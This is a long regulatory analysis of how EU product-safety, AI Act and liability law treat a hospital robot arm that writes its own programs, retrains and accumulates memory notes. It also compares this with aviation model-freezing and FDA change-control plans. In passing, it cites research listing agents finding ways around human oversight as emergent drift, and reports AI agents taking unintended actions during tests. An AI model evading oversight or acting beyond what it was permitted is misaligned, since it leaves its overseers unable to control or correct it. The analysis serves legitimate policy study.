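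Under the Omnibus's transition rule for high-risk AI in general, a company that has sold at least one unit of a model before the new requirements apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. The Commission has not yet decided whether machinery will get an equivalent rule. If machinery does, a robot first sold in July 2028 could stay on the market under the old requirements for years, and the new programs it wrote would presumably not count as a change of design.

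### Whether a planning agent is a safety component

The new requirements will cover only AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. A part of a machine falls into that class only if it is a safety component and EU product law requires a third-party assessment of the product. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define "safety component" differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, it is a part that a company sells separately for a safety function and that the machine could run without. The arm's built-in planner plainly does not meet that definition.

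The AI Act's definition covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunctioning endangers people or property. The Omnibus clarified that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks. According to recital 7, this excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. The planner's purpose is to automate deliveries, so it does not fulfil a safety function. But the intended purpose also depends on sales material, so if the manufacturer's brochure advertises an agent that "plans safely around patients", it may give the planner a safety function.

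The Omnibus kept the part of the definition about dangerous failures. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, show how much it may cover. One example is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. Another example is a system that directs a crop sprayer and might fail to detect someone standing nearby. The Commission counts incorrect outputs and drift as possible failures, but the danger has to be more than theoretical.

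The planner in an agent that stacks glass bottles on a moving crate is probably a safety component under the AI Act. Such an agent is more like the crop sprayer than the Commission's harmless example, a toy that recommends music. A plan that puts people in danger is an incorrect output in any useful sense, and the guidelines do not require a broken part. The manufacturer could still argue that nothing failed, because the agent produced a valid program and the arm carried it out.

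That still does not make it high-risk, because the machine is a robot arm, which is on neither of the Regulation's two lists and so does not require third-party assessment. For this purpose, the Commission treats products on both lists alike, including those in Part B whose manufacturers can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. An unlisted machine does not qualify, even if a failure of its planner would be dangerous.

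| Question | Planning agent | Built-in camera network that stops the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Is its purpose to prevent harm? | No | Yes |
| Could its failure endanger people? | Probably | Yes |
| Is it a safety component under the AI Act? | Probably | Yes |
| Is it on either of the Regulation's lists? | No | Only if it counts as self-evolving |
| Is it high-risk AI? | Probably not | Only if it counts as self-evolving |

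A company that sells the camera separately would be supplying high-risk AI even if the camera's network never changes, because Part B lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". If the arm's manufacturer builds the same frozen network into its own machine, and the narrow reading of "self-evolving" is right, the network is on neither list and is not high-risk. This difference is odd, because a nurse would depend on the network equally in both cases.

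A planner might still become high-risk through its connection with a safety system. The law firm Gowling WLG reports in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines* that the Commission may treat interconnected AI systems as a single system, so companies cannot escape the rules by dividing a product into modules. Arthur Cox, another law firm, adds in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* that this extends to AI agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Delivering gloves is not such a purpose, but if the planner and a learning camera system shared one model, an authority might well assess them together. A manufacturer that keeps them on separate computers, as safety engineers would advise anyway, has a better case for separate assessment.

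All of this could change, because the guidelines are a draft that predates the Omnibus. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, by the software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

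### Objections from workers and industry

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* opposes, on workers' behalf, moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope. It calls the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo" and argues that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. It also warns that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude critical systems such as AI-supported braking. It argues that designers should remain responsible when new technology creates new risks at work.

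The complaint about delay is fairly weak, because leaving machinery under Section A would not have protected workers any sooner. The Omnibus set the same date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI in products that remain there, such as lifts and toys. The Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour will also apply from January 2027. The point about standards is stronger, because standards are voluntary and the Commission has not yet written the binding requirements.

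In the braking example, a manufacturer might describe the AI-supported braking as a comfort feature, which would not be a safety function. The braking would still be a safety component under the current definition because people could get hurt if it failed. If legislators deleted the wording about dangerous failures, whether the braking counted as a safety component would depend on how the manufacturer described it.

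Industry mainly argues that companies should not have to do the same work twice. Mahler, writing before the Omnibus, gives the example of a learned emergency stop, which would have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation requires a year's data on safety-related decisions, while the AI Act requires logs of events for at least six months. The manufacturer would have needed two sets of records for the same stop button and faced two overlapping sets of rules on human oversight. The legislators gave the possible overlap between the two laws as a reason for the move.

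IBF Solutions reports that a joint position paper from industry also asked for the Machinery Regulation's AI provisions to be postponed until at least 24 months after the official guidance is complete. Even if the Commission publishes the whole guide this month, that would mean December 2028 at the earliest. The Omnibus removed the double set of rules but did not postpone the provisions on self-evolving behaviour. Manufacturers can fairly complain about having to apply an undefined term without guidance, but that is a better reason to finish the guidance than to leave machines that learn during use without specific rules for two more years.

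### Standards available now

Most existing machinery standards will probably remain in use under the new Regulation. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, from CECE, the association of European construction equipment makers, reports that the Commission intends to carry over the vast majority of those harmonised under the old directive. Experts must first check them against the new and changed requirements. CECE's *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* puts the number of these checks at about 800 and gives 2026 as the target for the first official list. In April, the group was still waiting for the Commission's first decision on standards under the new Regulation, according to its *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026).

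The arm's manufacturer can use standards that the Commission carries over from the old directive for the brakes or the emergency stop, but these are unlikely to cover how to define the task of a robot that takes spoken requests. New standards are being developed for some of the new requirements. One of them, prEN 50742, on protecting machines against accidental or deliberate corruption, was still in development in April, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group status report* (2026).

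The AI Act's standards are late too, and in the Omnibus, the legislators gave this delay as one reason for postponing the requirements for high-risk AI. The permission to use these standards for machinery therefore helps only once the EU has published their references. Even then, it would help the manufacturer with a learned camera system that counts as high-risk, but probably not with the agent that decides to use a crate as a tray.

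## When changed behaviour counts as a new product, and who answers for harm

The manufacturer normally assesses the hospital arm once, before the sale. EU law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change large enough that the law treats the result as a new product. A workshop that rebuilds an old table saw may make such a change, and if it does, it takes over the manufacturer's duties. The arm is harder to judge because its behaviour can change without anyone working on it. EU law also defines "substantial modification" in more than one way.

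### Three definitions of a substantial modification

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change to a machine is substantial only if it happens after the sale, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. When the joinery workshop adds an automatic feed to its saw, the modification is substantial if the feed needs a light curtain wired into the stop circuit, but probably not if a fixed metal cover is enough.

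The Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guide to EU product rules, has a separate test for software, which Nannini and colleagues describe in their April 2026 analysis of AI agents. A software change creates a new product if it alters the original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. This test covers more changes than the Machinery Regulation does because it applies whatever the remedy. But the guide is not binding, so the Regulation's definition takes precedence for machinery.

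Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification, and the July amendments left that definition unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or modifies the system's intended purpose. An update that stopped an agent from keeping proper logs could therefore count, even if it put nobody in more danger.

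The arm may never come under that definition. Since the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to AI in machines, and Article 3 is not one of them. The Commission could copy the definition into the machinery rules due in 2028, but it would then matter only for AI that counts as high-risk. For now, the definition matters more for stand-alone systems, such as agents that screen job applicants. Applying it to the arm still shows how much depends on the wording.

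### A new program, a retrained model and a year of notes

The manufacturer sold the arm as a machine that writes programs, so writing the one that used a crate as a tray was ordinary operation, much as cutting is for a saw. An authority could still call the program a digital modification and ask whether the manufacturer had foreseen it. The manufacturer foresaw new programs in general but not this use of a crate. If it had to foresee each program, the arm might need a new assessment several times a day, but if foreseeing programs in general is enough, nothing the arm composes will ever be a substantial modification.

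Only the general reading is workable, and it is stricter than it looks. If the tray is not a modification, it is part of the product that the manufacturer originally assessed and signed for, so the manufacturer can't argue that the arm became a different machine after delivery.

The Machinery Regulation counts a change as a substantial modification only if it calls for a remedy on the regulation's list, which oddly leaves out some of the arm's worst hazards. The tray could in principle qualify, because a load sensor connected to the safety controller might stop the arm from driving off with loose boxes. No guard or sensor of that kind would stop the arm from putting a patient's walking frame in the storeroom, so that behaviour can't qualify, even if the patient falls.

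Retraining is easier to recognise as a change because it alters the model file. The nightly retraining of the gripping model is not a substantial change if the manufacturer planned it, but the original risk assessment has to cover it.

Suppose the hospital's own technicians retrain the model, without asking the manufacturer, so that the arm can hold wet packaging, and the arm now grips twice as hard. If the safety controller already limits the force to a harmless level, the arm needs no new protection and the change is not substantial. If the technicians instead retrain the camera network that triggers the brakes, and it gets worse at detecting people who are crouching, the hospital may have to add a laser scanner and connect it to the safety controller, which would make the retraining a substantial modification.

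The Blue Guide's test can be circular in the same case. The arm's performance has changed and the risk has increased, but the test also requires someone to supply the modified arm or put it into service. The Machinery Regulation defines putting into service as the *first* use of a machine in the EU, and the arm has been working for a year. The test is met if the hospital sells the retrained arm to a clinic. If the hospital keeps using the arm itself, the next use is a first use only if the retrained arm already counts as a new product, which is what the test is supposed to decide.

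Stored memory causes the most trouble. Suppose the arm saves 200 notes in a year, such as "ward B wants deliveries quickly" or "loose boxes travel well on a crate". If each note raised the risk of an accident by 1%, the arm would end the year with about 7.3 times its original risk (1.01²⁰⁰). No single note would justify a new assessment. The change becomes obvious only if somebody compares the arm with the one the manufacturer assessed, rather than with the arm as it was the day before. The Blue Guide and the AI Act both refer to the initial assessment, which suggests that comparison. The Machinery Regulation refers to "a modification", so an authority would have to decide whether 200 notes together count as one.

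The AI Act's alternative condition, a modified intended purpose, probably isn't met here. The Act defines the purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If an arm gradually comes to spend most of its day moving patients' belongings, its use has changed but those documents haven't. A hospital might change the purpose by deliberately giving the arm another job, but it is hard to see how the arm's notes could do so.

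| Change to the arm | Machinery Regulation | Blue Guide's software test | AI Act, if its definition applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| New program from the 20 skills | No | No, if the assessment covered composing programs | No, if the assessment covered composing programs |
| Nightly retraining, planned and assessed by the manufacturer | No | No | No |
| Retraining by the hospital alone | Only if the added risk needs a listed remedy | Probably, if the risk rises | Probably, if compliance suffers |
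| Slow shift through stored notes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Drift that leaves no trace

Nannini and colleagues sort an agent's changes by whether the provider anticipated them. An agent may choose tools from a documented catalogue, pick up a pattern within a session or look up documents without counting as modified, as long as the provider foresaw, tested, documented and risk-assessed these behaviours. This test is stricter than the Act's wording, "foreseen or planned". Under it, a manufacturer could not write "the arm may find new ways to carry things" in its technical file and then treat every unexpected behaviour as foreseen.

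Learning that alters the model after sale may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it, though Article 43(4) of the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance. Nannini and colleagues consider "emergent behavioral drift" the source of the hardest cases. An agent might discover new ways to use its tools, build up a memory that shifts its behaviour, combine tools to go beyond its documented uses, or find ways around human oversight. A provider that can't detect or describe this drift can't tell whether the agent is still within the limits of the assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market.

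The tray example could be classified either way. The arm chose from 20 documented skills, which is anticipated behaviour, but it combined them in a way nobody had described. Whether the result goes beyond the documented uses depends on how broadly the manufacturer described those uses.

The requirements for high-risk AI did not yet apply when the paper appeared in April, so its conclusion that the ban is "the current legal position" was already too strong. In May, according to the Council of the EU, negotiators agreed to delay the requirements until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Until the relevant date, a company that sells such an agent does not breach these requirements, though it may breach other laws.

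The argument is better for the period after those dates, but the sale is unlawful because of the lack of records. The agent has not yet drifted when it is sold, though it may already be badly designed. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly so that people can identify a possible substantial modification. An agent that can drift without leaving any trace in its logs fails this requirement from its first day. Its provider can fix that part of the problem by keeping versioned records of the agent's memory, tools and rules.

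Even with good records, some cases would require judgment. The arm's log might show that it carries more loose piles each month, but someone would still have to decide how many are too many. Nannini and colleagues recommend thresholds that trigger a reassessment. They also write that no published method yet exists for demonstrating that a system of several agents conforms despite drift. They cite Rath's study as empirical evidence that drift can be measured, although it is a simulation.

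The conclusion has little direct effect on the arm, because its planner is probably not high-risk, but the paper's more general criticism does apply. Nannini and colleagues think the deepest tension in the current framework is that EU product law treats a modification as an event, with a date and a new act of supply, whereas an agent's behaviour can shift continuously. The 200 notes are a good example of such a shift.

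### A modification without a modifier

Someone has to take over the manufacturer's duties after a substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation defines a manufacturer as a natural or legal person, so the arm itself can't be one. But it is not obvious who made the change when it results from notes the arm has collected over a year.

The hospital's nurses supplied much of the information, but telling the arm where infusion bags belong is ordinary use, which the instructions invite. If ordinary use could make a hospital the manufacturer, the hospital would have to declare that a machine complies with the rules without being able to inspect its model or having seen its source code. Another company may have changed the arm's behaviour by replacing a hosted language model, but it may not know that the arm exists. An attacker who planted false notes cannot be expected to apply for a conformity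 assessment.

The original manufacturer is the best candidate, because it chose to sell an arm with a memory and can limit what the memory stores or clear it regularly. However, if the manufacturer foresaw the effect of the notes, there was no substantial modification, and if it did not, it is a stretch to say that it carried one out. Either way, the definition of substantial modification does not clearly oblige anyone to repeat the assessment. The manufacturer must still correct a non-compliant machine, and the authorities can still use their powers, but only after somebody notices the problem.

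According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's non-binding guidelines for general-purpose AI models treat a company as the provider of a modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to adapt it. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures compute rather than the effect on behaviour. A hospital that fills a robot's memory with bad notes can change how the robot behaves without doing any training, so it would not reach the threshold.

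The Commission still has to publish the guidelines on substantial modification that the AI Act requires, and the guide to the Machinery Regulation is due this month. In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the Commission's AI Office on agents or on behaviour that changes during use, and the AI Act's official help desk called its considerations on agents "only preliminary". A guide could usefully explain whether small changes count cumulatively and who has to add them up, but it could not create a duty that the legislation doesn't contain.

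### Plans to revise the common framework

The Commission could propose such a duty when it revises the New Legislative Framework, the template for the Machinery Regulation and similar laws. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains that the framework focuses on the moment a product first reaches the market, but that the official 2022 evaluation found compliance might need to be "assessed dynamically".

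But the evaluators were thinking of recycling and repair. Ashton reports that the main themes of the latest public consultation were digital product passports, the circular economy and the bodies that assess conformity. A rule for repaired products can start from a repairer and a date, as the current rules do. Such a rule would help when technicians retrain the gripping model, but not with the notes. A digital product passport, a kind of electronic identity card for each product, might list the arm's software version, but that version stays the same all year.

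The Environmental Coalition on Standards wants refurbished products to keep their presumption of conformity, with any new assessment focusing on the refurbishing process. A similar approach could be useful for AI agents, where an assessor could examine how an arm acquires and discards notes instead of reassessing the whole arm after each note.

In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) propose reassessing robots and AI agents after a major software update, after a set period of use such as 12 months, or when people report significant changes. Reassessment would then not always depend on finding a modification. They are mainly concerned with relationships, such as when a cleaning robot becomes an elderly person's main companion without any technical change. But a yearly check would also catch an arm whose risk had multiplied by seven, without anyone having to establish which note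 was responsible.

The Commission's proposals are expected in the third quarter of 2026 (European Parliament, 2026). The political pressure comes mostly from concerns about online shopping. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported on a draft law that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement. Stronger enforcement could also help with robots. Ashton notes that authorities checked only 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, and that the industry association Orgalim thinks national authorities concentrate on consumer goods. An inspector is unlikely to discover by chance that a robot arm in a hospital store now behaves differently.

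### Product liability after the sale

Perhaps the law doesn't need to settle all this in advance. A manufacturer that has to pay for every injury has a reason to keep the arm safe whether or not the latest change counts as substantial. The EU has had common product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. Member states must bring the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, so an arm sold this week would still fall under the old rules.

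The directive makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured patient must prove the damage and that a defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. It expressly covers software. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable in this way. This matters because many such companies build their agents on someone else's model.

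The arm's manufacturer would find it hard to blame later changes in the arm. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A saved 21st skill is arguably a new feature, though a program that the arm writes and then deletes is less clearly one. But the directive's recitals also state that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, which covers the tray case whether or not the arm learned anything.

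A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification that is still under the manufacturer's control. Being able to send software updates counts as control, so a manufacturer could have control over a connected robot for as long as the robot lasts.

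Ning and Ding object that product liability law presumes manufacturers control their products, and that adaptation undermines this presumption. The directive largely meets this objection because it does not require manufacturers to be able to predict how their products will behave. The arm's manufacturer may not know what program the arm will write next, but it can still send the arm an update.

The directive also addresses the missing date. Under its recitals, if an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, that product counts as newly supplied or put into service at the time of the modification. This covers the arm that retrains at night and starts work in the morning. But the directive relies first on the product safety rules for the meaning of "substantial", so the problems with those rules apply here too. A hospital that substantially modifies the arm outside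 the manufacturer's control can itself become liable as a manufacturer, and it and the original manufacturer may dispute what the latter foresaw.

The manufacturer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Member states may keep this defence. It would be weak for the gloves, since everyone knows that loose boxes slide, even if nobody thought of the crate. It might succeed if a neural network failed in a more unusual way.

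### What compensation cannot do

A patient who breaks a hip because the arm removed a walking frame would rather have avoided the injury than be compensated for it. Liability can prevent such accidents only by making them expensive enough for the manufacturer to change the design. Suppose 1,000 arms cause four injuries a year, and each injury leads to €150,000 in compensation. The manufacturer pays €600 per arm per year, so a sensor that prevents all four injuries for €500 per arm per year is worth fitting. If only a third of the victims can prove their claims, the expected compensation falls to €200 per arm per year, and the sensor costs more than it saves the manufacturer.

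Claims are hard to prove when an agent discards its programs. The directive helps by letting courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also make presumptions where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But the manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has. If the arm never saved the program or the camera images, the manufacturer has nothing to disclose and may even benefit from having kept no log.

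Liability also works only if someone can pay. Insurers normally provide the money, but Nannini and colleagues warn that insurers cannot price a risk that changes faster than they can update their models. The paper links this problem to insurers' use of broad exclusions to withdraw from covering AI. Without insurance, a large manufacturer could pay from its own funds, but a small one might go bankrupt after its first serious accident.

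The directive compensates for injury and for damage to private property, but not for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the arm drops the hospital's infusion bags, the hospital has to rely on its contract or on national law. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA contrasts it with JPMorgan's decision to leave customers with the losses from an AI agent, but the new rules would not reverse that decision. The manufacturer also owes nothing for a near miss, even though near misses may be the best warning available.

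The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against companies that use AI, but it later withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. One question is who should answer for harm that AI agents cause in tests before commercial release. Product liability is a poor fit for such harm because manufacturers are generally exempt until they put a product on the market or into service. Anthropic reported unintended actions on real websites, some of which happened during such tests.

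Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring back AI liability rules. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." But the existing directive already covers exploding chargers, and would cover an arm that injures a patient. New rules would be more useful for financial losses, careless users and harm during testing.

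None of these rules determines whether the other 999 arms should keep working after one has hurt somebody. Product safety authorities can restrict or recall them, but a court awarding damages to one patient normally can't. Liability is therefore a useful addition to safety assessment, particularly for behaviour no assessor could have listed, but a poor replacement for it.

### Agents without a body

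The new liability rules cover software agents, but most of the safety rules that apply before sale do not, which is the opposite of the problem with the arm. Suppose the hospital uses a software agent to monitor stock and order supplies, and it replaces some infusion tubing with a cheaper type that doesn't fit the hospital's pumps. This could harm a patient as easily as if the arm had brought the wrong tubing, but the Machinery Regulation does not apply because the agent has no moving parts.

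The AI Act regulates some software agents before sale, depending on what they do. In an example from Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties, even if both use the same technology. A company that sells a general-purpose agent may not know which job its customers will choose. Nannini and colleagues advise such companies to exclude high-risk uses, both in the contract and technically, or to design for the strictest rules they can foresee.

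Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied to consumer products that no specific law covers. It would not help the hospital, whose ordering agent is a professional tool. It might cover an agent that plans meals for people with allergies, if software alone can be a "product". The Regulation could support that reading, since it defines a product as "any item" and tells assessors to consider learning functions where relevant. But the mention of learning functions does not settle the question, because a physical product, such as a toy robot, can also have them.

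Nannini and colleagues think that pure software is probably outside the General Product Safety Regulation. The legislators added software to the definition of a product in the liability directive but left it out of this Regulation, which they were working on at about the same time. The Commission had earlier recommended including it. The omission therefore looks deliberate, and the narrow reading seems more convincing. Under that reading, the seller of the meal planner would have to compensate a customer who had an allergic reaction to a dangerous recipe, but this Regulation would not have required it to check the recipes.

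The Cyber Resilience Act does cover stand-alone software, and its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). However, its essential requirements concern cybersecurity. If an attacker breaks into the hospital's ordering agent and makes it buy the wrong tubing, the manufacturer may have failed to protect the agent as the Act requires. The Act does not address the same purchase when the agent makes it by itself, without any security flaw. Nannini and colleagues conclude that, for software agents that are not high-risk, no EU law currently requires anyone to show before sale that normal operation will not harm people.

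## Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators can avoid some disputes over which later changes count as substantial by deciding this when they approve the product. Aviation regulators do this by approving one fixed version of the software and reassessing every later version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers have a list of future changes approved along with the product.

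### Freezing the software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a model that stays fixed in service "learned AI" and one that keeps changing "learning AI". Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a designer may train a better model on data recorded in flight, but has to show that each new version is safe. This would be impossible for learning AI because the model keeps changing, so the designer would have to show that the learning process is safe. The FAA gives this a lower priority and expected it to remain at the earliest research stage for more than three years. It thinks learning AI may need new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification.

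The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes much the same position. Its 2024 guidance covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, and initially excludes machine learning from the two most critical classes of aircraft software. The third version of the guidance, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and systems that operate with no human present. A developer can finish the trial and error before approval, so adding reinforcement learning doesn't mean the model may keep learning in flight.

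Binding rules are not yet final. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, and it excludes systems that learn online, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* on the drone website 120magl. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March and that a second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Industry seems content with the distinction between AI that has finished learning and AI that keeps learning in use. SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) presented a draft standard whose first issue covers only "non-adaptive" machine learning, and the US aerospace association AIA also wants regulators to keep the two kinds of AI separate.

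*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes what the FAA has accepted so far. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the company and the FAA could work out what evidence a neural network needs with little risk to a flight. They agreed on a method of showing compliance, which the FAA then approved. Freezing also has to cover the computer that runs the network. Under EASA's approach, the paper explains, a change to that computer requires an analysis of which parts of the assessment to repeat.

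A frozen model can become outdated as the world around it changes. If the hospital's supplier puts its gloves in new boxes, a frozen robot arm may keep picking the wrong size until the manufacturer has assessed an update. If each assessment takes six weeks, the manufacturer can release at most eight updates a year, and a known fault may stay in service during the assessment. The FAA acknowledges that having to assess each version limits how often a designer can release updates.

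Freezing the model doesn't make the arm predictable. If it did, a hospital might accept that drawback. A frozen model is a fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs. The altitude network's inputs are measurements with known ranges and its output is one number, so testers can sample the ranges closely and check the outputs. They can't do the same for the arm, because its inputs are whatever nurses say and whatever the cameras capture, and its output is a program. The model was already frozen when the arm put the gloves on the crate. Wiping the arm's memory every night wouldn't solve this either, because the arm could invent the tray again the next morning.

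### The three parts of a change plan

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make changes that the FDA authorised with the original application, instead of filing a new application for each significant update. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), applies to all three main routes to the US market: showing that a device is equivalent to one already on sale, getting a new type of low- or moderate-risk device classified, and getting full approval for the riskiest devices. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* and Ropes & Gray (2024) both describe the December 2024 version, which already allowed such pre-authorised changes.

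The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications states what the manufacturer intends to change. The changes have to be specific enough to test and should keep the device within its intended use.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers the collection of data, retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update to users.
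- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might affect one another, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA reviews all three before the device goes on sale. Afterwards the manufacturer can release a listed change under the plan without asking again, but only if it follows the protocol and the new version passes.

The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan. The manufacturer has to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and if so, apply to the FDA before selling the changed device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a flowchart for this decision. A significant change to the plan itself normally needs a new application too, so manufacturers can't avoid the rule by rewriting the plan later.

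By mid-2025, the FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, but only a small minority had such a plan. Most of the listed devices had reached the market before the guidance was final.

### A plan for an X-ray classifier

Take an imaginary program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it as more images come in. The plan might look like this:

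| Entry | What the manufacturer writes |
|---|---|
| Modification | Retrain the network on new X-rays from five named makes of machine; same network design, same kind of output |
| Data | At least 5,000 new images from three or more hospitals, each labelled by two radiologists |
| Test | 500 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,500 without, none of them used in training |
| Collapsed lungs found | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval at least 90% |
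| Healthy lungs cleared | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval at least 88% |
| Patient groups | At least 88% of collapsed lungs found in each group by age, sex and type of machine |
| Release | Two weeks running silently beside the old version, which stays available |
| Main risk | More false alarms, which would delay other urgent patients; controlled by the limit on healthy lungs |

A retrained version finds 470 of the 500 collapsed lungs, or 94%. The lower end of the interval is

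0.94 − 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500) ≈ 0.919

which is above 90%, so it passes. If it had found 460, or 92%, the lower end would have been about 89.6% and it would have failed, even though 92% sounds comfortably above the limit. It also clears 1,365 of the 1,500 healthy lungs, or 91%, with a lower end of 89.6% against a limit of 88%.

The new version finds only 86 of the 100 collapsed lungs imaged with portable machines. The minimum for each group is 88%, so the manufacturer has to keep the old version in use. A plan that tested only the overall figures would have allowed a version that does worse for patients too ill to leave their beds.

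The manufacturer could also cheat, perhaps unintentionally, by testing many versions until one passes. A version whose true rate is exactly 90% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the first limit by luck. If the manufacturer tried 20 such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test images.

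The numbers are invented, but a manufacturer could fill in every line before the sale because it knows what will change, radiologists can supply the right answers, and each new version can be kept from patients until someone has tested it.

### The same form for the robot arm

Some changes to the robot arm could be approved in advance in the same way. The manufacturer could plan to retrain the gripping model every three months, test it with 3,000 grips on 60 kinds of packaging, and require the upper end of the confidence interval for the slip rate to be below 1%. A version that let 20 boxes slip would pass, because the upper end would be 0.96%. The plan could also cover replacing the language model, with the manufacturer repeating the tests the arm originally passed.

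The trouble starts when the manufacturer tries to enter the motion programs that the arm will write in the hospital.

| Entry | Retrained gripping model | New motion program |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The gripping model | No installed software |
| Who starts the change, and how often | The manufacturer, four times a year | A nurse, perhaps 100 times a day |
| Test cases | 3,000 grips on known packaging | **Cannot be filled:** nobody knows the request or the state of the room |
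| Right answer | The box did not slip | **Cannot be filled in general:** it depends on who needs what, and where |
| Acceptance limit | Fewer than 1% slips | **Cannot be checked:** the program does not exist until the arm is about to run it |
| Impact assessment | Damaged or dropped boxes | **Only in broad terms,** such as "something may fall" |
| If it goes wrong | Restore the old model | Too late; the program has finished |

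The manufacturer could write "the arm may compose any program from its 20 skills" under modifications. This would be true, but the FDA expects the form to describe a change that someone can verify, and this entry covers the tray as well as the safe programs. The manufacturer also could not test each program as it came up, because 100 requests a day would need 100 hours of testing at an hour per test. If a law treats composing a program as ordinary operation, the manufacturer does not need the entry at all, and could have a complete and approved plan that leaves out most of what is new about the arm's behaviour.

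### Planned changes in the AI Act and in vehicle rules

The EU's AI Act has a much shorter version of the same idea. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

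The Act does not require a separate protocol with numerical limits, although a careful provider would need something similar to explain how the system stays compliant. Providers can assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, so the company that writes the list of permitted changes may be the only one to approve it. The FDA, by contrast, reviews every plan before the product is sold.

The exception doesn't directly cover machinery, though the Commission could copy it into the machinery rules due by 2028. The words "continue to learn" would then cause the same problem as "self-evolving", because they fit nightly retraining better than runtime composition. The exception's reference to performance is more promising, because it suggests that a provider could define a permitted range of results as well as a list of technical changes.

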